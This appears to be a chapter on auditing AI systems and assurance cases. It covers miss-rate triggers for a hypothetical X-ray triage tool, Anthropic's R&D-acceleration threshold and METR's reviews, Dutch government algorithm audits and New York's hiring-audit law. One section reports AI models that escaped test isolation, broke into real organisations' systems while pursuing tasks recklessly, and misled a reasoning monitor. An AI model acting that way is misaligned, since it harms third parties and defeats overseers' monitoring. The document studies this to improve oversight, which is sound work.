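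The group no longer has grounds for saying that the tool meets the earlier example criterion of 0.5 serious harms a year, but the result does not prove that the risk is now unacceptable. Eleven misses in 225 is a rate of 4.9%, which would mean about 0.49 serious harms a year in total, just within the criterion. But the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is now about 8%, which would mean a total of 0.77.

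A lower trigger would have given an earlier warning but more false alarms:

| Misses that set off the trigger | Chance per quarter if the rate is still 2% | Chance per quarter if the rate has doubled to 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 17% | 80% |
| 9 | 4% | 55% |
| 11 | 0.6% | 29% |

With a trigger of 7, the group would have at least one false alarm in about half of all years, and staff who keep investigating false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously. With a trigger of 11, the group would take ten months on average to notice that the miss rate had doubled. The group uses both values because the response to the lower one is less disruptive. A radiologist can look at seven images in less than an hour, whereas restricting the tool puts patients back in the old queue.

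The chance of a false alarm also rises with the number of indicators. If the group watched 20 independent indicators, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm per quarter, it would get at least one false alarm in about 18% of quarters.

The group has to fix these values in advance. After a bad quarter, someone can nearly always argue that one of the missed images was too faint to count, which would reduce the total from 11 to 10. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi wants AI developers to honour their thresholds even when they think a particular case should not count. He accepts that developers must sometimes relax a rule, because otherwise they could never risk writing a strict one, but he wants them to have much stronger reasons for changing it when a decision is pending. That seems right for hospitals too. The director could raise the trigger for next year, but this quarter's 11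 misses should still count.

### Finding the misses

Radiologists read every image, so they can spot a collapsed lung in an image that the tool did not flag, but the group learns of the miss only if somebody records it. If radiologists recorded only half of the misses, 11 would appear as five or six, close to the expected number. A quarter with no recorded misses should also worry the group. At a rate of 2%, that would happen only about 1% of the time, so it would more likely mean that people had stopped recording.

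The queue software could automatically compare each radiologist's report with the tool's flag, but this would not find a collapsed lung that both the tool and the radiologist had missed. Rereading a random sample would help little, because with 18 misses a year among, say, 90,000 unflagged images, a sample of 1,000 would usually contain none. The group would probably find more by looking up patients who later needed treatment for a collapsed lung and checking their earlier X-rays.

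### What follows a trigger

After a trigger, staff should limit the danger before looking for the cause. They can restrict the tool to the uses that still seem safe, or withdraw it.

Withdrawing a tool is sometimes the riskier choice. In the old queue, patients X-rayed on fixed machines suffered 1.95 serious harms a year. At the new miss rate they would suffer about 0.44, if the 1% estimate is right. Switching the tool off could therefore make the harm more than four times as high, so the planned response to 11 misses is a restriction rather than withdrawal.

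Suppose eight of the 11 missed images came from one machine that the group installed in the spring. Technicians stop sending its images to the tool, and radiologists read them first, along with the portable ones. The new machine has made the group's hazard analysis and testing out of date, so the group repeats the analysis and tests the tool on fresh urgent images from that machine, in case the misses were due to chance. If the tool passes, the director can sign a new acceptance that includes the machine.

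If the misses came from every machine, and neither the software nor the patients had changed, the most likely explanation would be a flaw in the original test. The group would then need new evidence for the whole claim that misses are rare. In either case, a duty manager may impose a restriction at once, but only the director may lift it, because lifting it means accepting the risk again.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

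A trigger is harder to use when people can measure the quantity it depends on only roughly and late. Anthropic has such a trigger for the speed of its own research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company's safety policy sets the threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress, if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes such a doubling or expects one.

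Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two in the public version of its August 2026 risk report, which covered the period up to 15 July. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. The central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

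METR, which had reviewed Anthropic's earlier reports, read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. It also found that the public report understated the acceleration. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

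"Less than two" correctly described 1.97, but it was misleading because nobody could measure the pace that precisely. METR's main analysis of Anthropic's benchmark scores put the pace as of October at 1.9 times the earlier rate, and other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Because the estimate was so uncertain and so close to the threshold, Anthropic should have told readers that it could not say which side of the threshold the pace was on.

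The evidence was also late. METR published its review 113 days after the end of the period it covered, about as long as the average interval between major model releases. On 2 November, Anthropic added to its share prospectus that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A benchmark can show faster progress only after researchers have built the better model, so anyone who waits for the benchmark will act after the research that the threshold was supposed to govern has been done.

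On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Counting expectations allows an earlier response but makes the decision harder to check. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Forecasts for future models were among the material METR could not share.

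Anthropic had also not fully settled how to respond to meeting the threshold. Its policy includes plans, such as recording all critical AI development and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and models, but the company said in November that it was still evaluating the implications. A developer that waits until it meets a threshold to settle its response has to do so while its research is speeding up.

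### Changes approved in advance

If every software update ended the acceptance, the vendor would have a reason to put off useful repairs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get some updates approved beforehand through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact (Federal Register, 2024). The agency reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer does not have to make a new submission for each change the plan covers. The current version of the guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

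The invented hospital group is in Britain, but its director could copy the idea. The plan might let the vendor retrain the model once a year on recent images but not extend it to children or portable machines. Each new version would have to pass a test on 900 urgent images taken on fixed machines and never seen by the vendor.

If the plan set the pass mark at no more than 18 misses, the number in the original test, a new version exactly as good as the old one would fail more than 40% of the time by chance. But if a looser rule let each version be half a percentage point worse than the one before, six updates could raise the miss rate from 2% to 5% without breaking the plan. The group should therefore compare every version with the first one that the director accepted.

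A regulator's approval of such a plan would not change the hospital's own conditions. The director's record allows only the tested version, so technicians would have to block every update until the director also accepted the plan.

### How fast evidence ages

Some evidence becomes outdated even if nobody changes anything on purpose. Gomez and colleagues rate how quickly audit findings lose their value at three levels of a frontier AI company:

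| What the auditor examined | Rate of ageing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour and abilities | High | New attacks and models keep appearing |
| The surrounding systems, such as logging and access control | Medium | These controls change more slowly than models |
| Governance, such as who can stop a release | Low | Companies seldom change these arrangements |

They also judge that an audit of all three levels goes out of date slowly, because controls at one level can reveal or make up for a loss at another. Such an audit costs the most, but a company could save money by testing its models before every release, its systems a few times a year and its governance once a year.

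These ratings are judgements by Gomez and colleagues, not measurements, and they suit frontier models better than the X-ray tool. The tool's model stays the same until someone updates it, while hospital rotas change every month. Evidence about the night shift could therefore go out of date sooner than evidence about the model. A finding about governance can also become false in a day, for example if the manager authorised to switch the tool off leaves and nobody takes over.

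### Continuous assurance

Several proposals from 2026 would have software update an assurance case as new evidence arrives. In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) want organisations to treat trustworthiness as a continuous signal instead of a static certificate. They point to cybersecurity, where companies moved from periodic checklists to constant monitoring of their controls. They compared 13 frameworks for auditing AI, including SMACTR, and found that these relied on documents and lacked the necessary automation. Their own proposal was rated ready for continuous use, but on a benchmark they designed themselves.

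In *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates*, Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) later tested part of the idea in an experiment with RepoAudit, an AI tool that looks for bugs in code. A company might use such a tool to decide whether to accept a change to its software. If the tool's provider replaces the underlying model without changing its name, the company is relying on tests of a model it no longer uses.

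Their assurance engine counts evidence only if it is recent enough and matches the current configuration. When the researchers switched RepoAudit from one OpenAI model to another, the engine discarded the results for the old one. If required evidence is missing, the verdict is "inconclusive", and the company's policy determines whether the code is blocked or let through as a recorded exception. After a change of policy, the engine recalculated a single verdict in at most 1.1 milliseconds and 1,000 verdicts in 1.62 seconds, within the five-second limit the researchers had set in advance.

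Those times cover only the recalculation from 80 stored runs. Lupo and colleagues did not measure how well RepoAudit finds bugs. Collecting new evidence takes much longer. For the X-ray tool, a similar engine could suspend the acceptance as soon as a hash changed, but the group would still have to wait for enough urgent patients to learn the new version's miss rate.

Software can compare 11 misses with a trigger of 11, but people have to judge whether the definition of a miss is sensible, whether a doctor's explanation for the rise is convincing and whether 0.49 serious harms a year is acceptable. The engine averages the scores for the parts of a claim, but the whole claim fails if any part that the company has marked as mandatory fails. This prevents good results from offsetting a dangerous one, provided that the right part has been marked. The engine also checks only the assumptions that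 people have entered.

### The test environment that was not isolated

Anthropic tests its models' hacking abilities without the safeguards it adds to released products, because it wants to know what the models themselves can do. This is safe only if the test environment is closed off from outside systems, an assumption that Anthropic relied on but did not monitor.

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents in which its models had reached the internet and broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the internet access to a misconfiguration that neither the company nor its testing partner knew about. The two organisations that Anthropic could contact had not noticed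 the intrusions.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it saw the first signs, before it had confirmed any incident. That was a good response, but the trigger came from another company's accident. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet before the tests, and watching the logs as they ran, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Both would have been simple indicators, since a single successful outside connection is enough to disprove the assumption that the tests could not reach the internet.

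In August Anthropic also found a set of transcripts that its first search had missed, and in them a fourth incident, from January. The assumption had therefore been false for about six months before anyone discovered it. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is only partly reassuring, because even if the four were a random sample of all such incidents, a scan that finds all four could still miss about half of the rest, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

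Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe that everything around them was simulated. In its September assessment, it concluded that the models had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that they had pursued their tasks recklessly. Its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe. The case for running such tests also depends on how models behave when the isolation fails, so repairing the connection was not enough.

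When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the incidents, the ones that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reviews the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious incident, because it accepted the model's mistaken claim that the environment was simulated. A person relying on that monitor's verdict would have wrongly believed this too.

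The company has since hardened its test environments, set requirements for its partners and agreed to an independent investigation by METR. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company's August report raised its overall assessment of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents. The blogger thezvi agrees that the rating should be no better than "low", but questions Anthropic's argument that monitoring its logs would reveal serious misbehaviour, since the company noticed these incidents only when it went back to look.

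### Retirement

An acceptance also ends when the organisation stops using the system. The auditor of the X-ray tool would first check that it is off at every hospital, including on backup servers, and that the vendor can no longer connect to the queue. The auditor would also look for other software that depends on the tool. For example, a staffing program that calls in another radiologist based on the number of flagged images might stop calling anyone in once the tool is off.

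Switching the tool off creates its own hazard. Patients would return to a queue that used to cause two serious harms a year, and radiologists used to the flags might be slower to look for urgent images themselves. The risk owner therefore has to accept the risk of whatever replaces the tool, and the auditor checks that this happened before the shutdown and that the night staff know about it.

Some records should be kept after the tool is retired. A patient may discover an injury years later, and investigators would then need the reading times, the signed acceptances and perhaps a copy of the exact version in use at the time. But the vendor may have no further reason to keep the patients' images. The auditor checks who keeps each item, for how long, and who can see it. A stored copy of a frontier model also needs protection from theft, because a thief could run it without any of the original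 safeguards.

Finally, the auditor can compare the predicted harm with what happened. The group predicted 0.23 serious harms a year, or about one over five years of use. If that prediction was right, the chance of four or more in five years is only about 3%. If the records show four, the group should find out which estimate was too low before using the same method for the next tool.

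## Whether audits and assurance cases improve safety

If the hypothetical X-ray tool harms about as many patients as the hospital group predicted, the group knows its estimate was accurate. It still doesn't know whether the audit and the assurance case protected anyone, because the tool might have been just as safe without them.

People who call an audit "effective" can mean that auditors find real faults (*detection*), that somebody then fixes them (*correction*), or that fewer people are hurt than would have been without the audit (*harm reduction*). An auditor might discover that radiologists miss the four-hour limit at night, and the hospital group might hire another radiologist, yet just as many patients could come to harm if four hours is already too long to wait.

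| Kind of effectiveness | Study that could show it |
|---|---|
| Detection | Give auditors some systems with known faults and some sound ones, then count the faults they find and their false alarms |
| Correction | Return after a set time and check whether each reported fault is still there |
| Harm reduction | Choose at random which systems to audit, then count the harms in both groups |

A trial to test whether audits reduce harm may have to be very large. Suppose that a tool causes 0.4 serious harms a year in each hospital group that uses it, and that audits would halve this. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 120 years of use with audits and 120 without. They could get this by following 24 hospital groups with audits and 24 without for five years. Nobody appears to have run such a trial for AI audits, so the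 direct evidence comes from much smaller studies.

### Pilot audits

Benbouzid and colleagues audited two systems from their own research consortium. One gives engineers a ranked list of recommended settings for a safety-critical component. The auditors found that the screen did not clearly show how uncertain the recommendations were, and that nobody recorded which settings the engineers chose. They suggested an experiment that shuffles the list to see whether engineers keep picking the top entry when a better one is further down, which would mean they rely on the ranking too much.

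The other system was the vision software of GARMI, a robot that helps older people with rehabilitation exercises and stops if it detects pain in a person's face. The auditors asked the project to show that it complied with data protection law and to keep better records. They did not report how often the software misses pain, because the project's data and models were not yet available. They had audited the settings tool too late to access some of the data and models from its development.

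Both pilots are evidence that audits can detect problems, though mostly missing records and explanations. Benbouzid and colleagues do not report whether the developers carried out the recommendations.

Kim and colleagues tried their assurance framework on a private company's tool for labelling documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed 11 people who had managed, built or used the tools. The interviews suggested three reasons why the company had already scrapped its tool: its leaders had wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, there was little evidence that the project was feasible, and nobody had adequately consulted the future users. At the housing agency, one user wanted to know how the tool affected people in need of housing but had no way to find out.

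An auditor who looked only at a model's accuracy would have missed these problems. But the researchers already knew the document tool had failed when they looked for reasons, and they had used the same interviews to design parts of the framework. The housing tool was therefore the only fresh test. They also did not collect either system's data, performance results or documentation, so they tried out the interviews but not the part of the framework that examines outcomes.

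Six experts then heard a ten-minute presentation and mostly expected the framework to work, though one could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance. Kim and colleagues describe their evidence as exploratory and say that truly testing effectiveness would require a randomised study over several years. They are more careful than most, since an earlier review they cite found that about two thirds of tools for responsible AI come without even suggestive evidence that they are usable or effective.

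### What national audit offices found

National audit offices can examine government algorithms whether or not the agencies using them volunteer. In *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit compared nine algorithms with requirements for governance, data, privacy, IT controls and ethics. Three met all the basic requirements, including one used to decide whether people are medically fit to drive, and six did not. The court chose the nine using a risk analysis, as it explains in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), so the result doesn't mean that two thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would fail.

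Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The tax authority's benefits department was one of the bodies with weak IT controls. Its automated rules calculate €15.8 billion in benefits a year for 5.7 million households, according to a government letter to the lower house of the Dutch parliament. Another body could not check for itself whether its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly, which could lead to discrimination.

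These are faults in controls, and a missing control does not prove that anyone was harmed. The police used a system called CAS to forecast where and when crime was likely, and the court found that they had not properly checked it for bias. The responsible minister told the Tweede Kamer that the court could not conclude from this whether the system had discriminated, because the court had not examined the algorithm in more depth.

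Correction was slow and disputed. The minister asked the police to tighten their procedures for recording bias checks, but a later answer to the Tweede Kamer (2022) said the court should have judged CAS by a separate law on police data rather than general data protection law. The police eventually dropped the system. In PrivacyWeb's *Antwoord op vragen van het lid El Abassi* (2026), the government says they did so because its exact operational value was unclear. By then, the police had spent a year and a half improving how they review their algorithms. The audit may have contributed to both changes, but the timing alone cannot show that. It is also unknown how much harm the withdrawal prevented, because nobody established whether CAS discriminated.

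The Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets. According to the court, its staff then had more work to do by hand and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

Two years later the court counted the government's AI systems. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that the government was using or had tested 433, that it had not properly assessed the dangers of about half, and that only 5% were in the public register. The court's report (Algemene Rekenkamer) adds that organisations rated 30 systems as high risk. The organisations had an incentive to choose a lower rating, because the EU AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems.

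Repeated audits can show whether an organisation has improved. In 2023 New York State's comptroller found that New York City lacked "an effective AI governance framework" (City & State, 2023). Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that a later audit by the same office found the city still relied on its agencies to report their own AI tools. The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That could mean better reporting, or just that the agencies use more AI.

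### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, to publish a summary of the audit and to notify candidates. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

For each sex and ethnic group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

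impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

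Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in these reports were below 0.8. This is not reassuring, because several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Publishing a low ratio can expose an employer to a discrimination claim, which may cost far more than the fine for publishing nothing.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits published by November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. In 83%, the auditors did not know the race or sex of some applicants, which can change the ratio substantially. If the example above included 50 more applicants of unknown sex, all of them women, and the tool rejected them all, it would have selected 40 of 150 women and the ratio would fall to 0.53. If it selected all 50, the ratio would rise to 1.2.

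When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that all the missing applicants belonged to one group, which they accept is unlikely, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%.

Some audits could not have detected bias. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of data from real applicants, and in some of these the auditors generated the scores randomly. Random scores are about equal across groups on average, even if the real tool is biased.

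The state comptroller later audited the city's enforcement of the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Because two teams examined the same material, this resembles a detection study. If all 17 problems were real, the department missed about 94% of them. The comptroller's staff also made test calls about AI hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations.

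None of this shows whether discrimination in hiring rose or fell. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot find out, because they don't know which employers use the tools and see results only from those that publish. One employer told them that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, but that helps applicants only if its human recruiters are less biased than the tools. The law is a poor test of audits in general because employers could largely decide whether to take part, but it does show that a duty to audit achieves little without a clear scope and an authority that checks compliance.

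### What a narrow audit leaves out

Even if every employer complied, the audits would cover only a small part of what can go wrong. Wright and colleagues mention a 2023 settlement with the federal employment regulator over software that automatically rejected older applicants. Such software could have perfect impact ratios if it selected men and women, and every ethnic group, at the same rate. An auditor who began with the definition stage would probably have found the age rule by reading how the software was supposed to work.

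A lifecycle auditor would also ask whether a high score predicts good work, who can overrule the tool and who watches its results after launch. The employer's own settings matter too, because two employers can use the same tool with different cut-off scores. Local Law 144 also lets an employer rely on pooled data that may include few or none of its own applicants.

But a narrow audit can measure something that a broad one misses. The Dutch auditors examined five areas and still could not say whether the police system discriminated. Comparing its forecasts for different neighbourhoods with reliable crime data might have helped them tell. A second auditor can also recalculate an impact ratio in minutes, but would find it hard to check someone else's judgement about governance. In *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms*, Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe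 (2025) point out that AI audits have no standard procedures, which makes broad audits by different offices hard to compare.

### Assurance cases in older industries

Engineers have used assurance cases for decades, but research on their benefits is thin. For NASA, Rinehart, Rowanhill and Knight (2017), in *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, spent a year reviewing more than 50 sources and interviewing nearly a dozen practitioners. They identified seven claims that people make for assurance cases:

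- They succeed where they are suitable.
- They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone.
- They allocate responsibility better.
- They organise information better.
- They help with modern certification problems.
- They offer an efficient route to certification.
- They are a practical way to show due diligence.

None of these is a claim that fewer people are harmed. The first is also hard to disprove, because after any failure a supporter can say that the method was unsuitable for that situation.

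Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, object that the NASA study relies entirely on earlier literature, little of it systematic, and on practitioners' accounts of their own work. People who write assurance cases for a living may well overrate them. Habli and colleagues consider the overall evidence for the value of safety cases poor. They have little reason to understate it, since they work at the University of York, which developed Goal Structuring Notation, a way of diagramming safety cases.

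They do not conclude that safety cases are useless, but they want researchers to compare them with alternatives such as detailed technical standards, because an organisation could spend the same money on other precautions. They also want studies of how safety cases affect engineers' behaviour. If the main benefit is that engineers come to understand a system while writing about it, a company that automated the writing could lose it.

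### Accident rates before and after

Comparing an industry's accidents before and after it adopted safety cases shows little about whether they work, because major accidents are too rare. Suppose an industry has one every ten years on average, adopts safety cases and then has none for ten years. The chance of an accident-free decade would be about 37% if safety cases made no difference and about 61% if they halved the risk. Such a decade is therefore only weak evidence that safety cases work, since it is less than twice as likely if they halve the risk as if they have no effect.

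The timing of adoption makes the comparison even less reliable. The Piper Alpha disaster led to safety cases for British offshore platforms, so the period before adoption includes an exceptionally bad accident. The next period would probably have looked better even without reform. The inquiry also made 105 other recommendations, and a fall in deaths would not show which of them helped. For reasons like these, *Ethical Assurance* concludes that statistically meaningful data on the causal effect of safety cases are hard to get.

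Researchers could learn more from systems that make frequent, smaller errors. An audit office responsible for hundreds of algorithms cannot examine them all in one year, so it could audit the most dangerous ones first and the rest in random order. After a year, it could compare wrong decisions and successful complaints in the audited systems with those in the systems not yet audited.

### Deciding on thin evidence

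Organisations have to decide whether to use audits and assurance cases before anyone has done such studies. One argument for using them is that they expose assumptions people would otherwise miss, and the evidence for this is fairly good. The pilot auditors found unstated assumptions about how people would use the tools, and the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case found weaknesses it had not listed. Someone still has to act on what is found. There is a little evidence that this happens too, since Anthropic revised parts of a risk report after questions from METR.

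Another argument for audits and assurance cases is that they assign responsibility. The Netherlands Court of Audit found two organisations that had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. An assurance case with a named risk owner would have made that gap obvious. But there is little evidence beyond practitioners' opinions that naming someone leads to better decisions, and three organisations signed the Nimrod safety case without noticing or correcting its faults.

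Researchers have studied the objection about cost least. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study worried about the time and money assurance takes, but no study described here measures whether the same money would prevent more harm elsewhere. Kim and colleagues suggest starting early, when problems are cheaper to fix. The document tool gives this some support, because a few conversations with its future users might have persuaded the company not to build it, though nobody calculated how much money that would have saved.

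The evidence that audits can create false confidence is stronger. One vendor in Gerchick and colleagues' collection wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group.

Critics also warn that people will write these documents only to get approval, and some of the New York audits look like examples. One auditor stated that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Nobody has examined a representative sample of audits or assurance cases, so it is not known how common the problem is. An organisation choosing an auditor can at least ask how many systems the auditor has failed, and what the owners of those systems did next.
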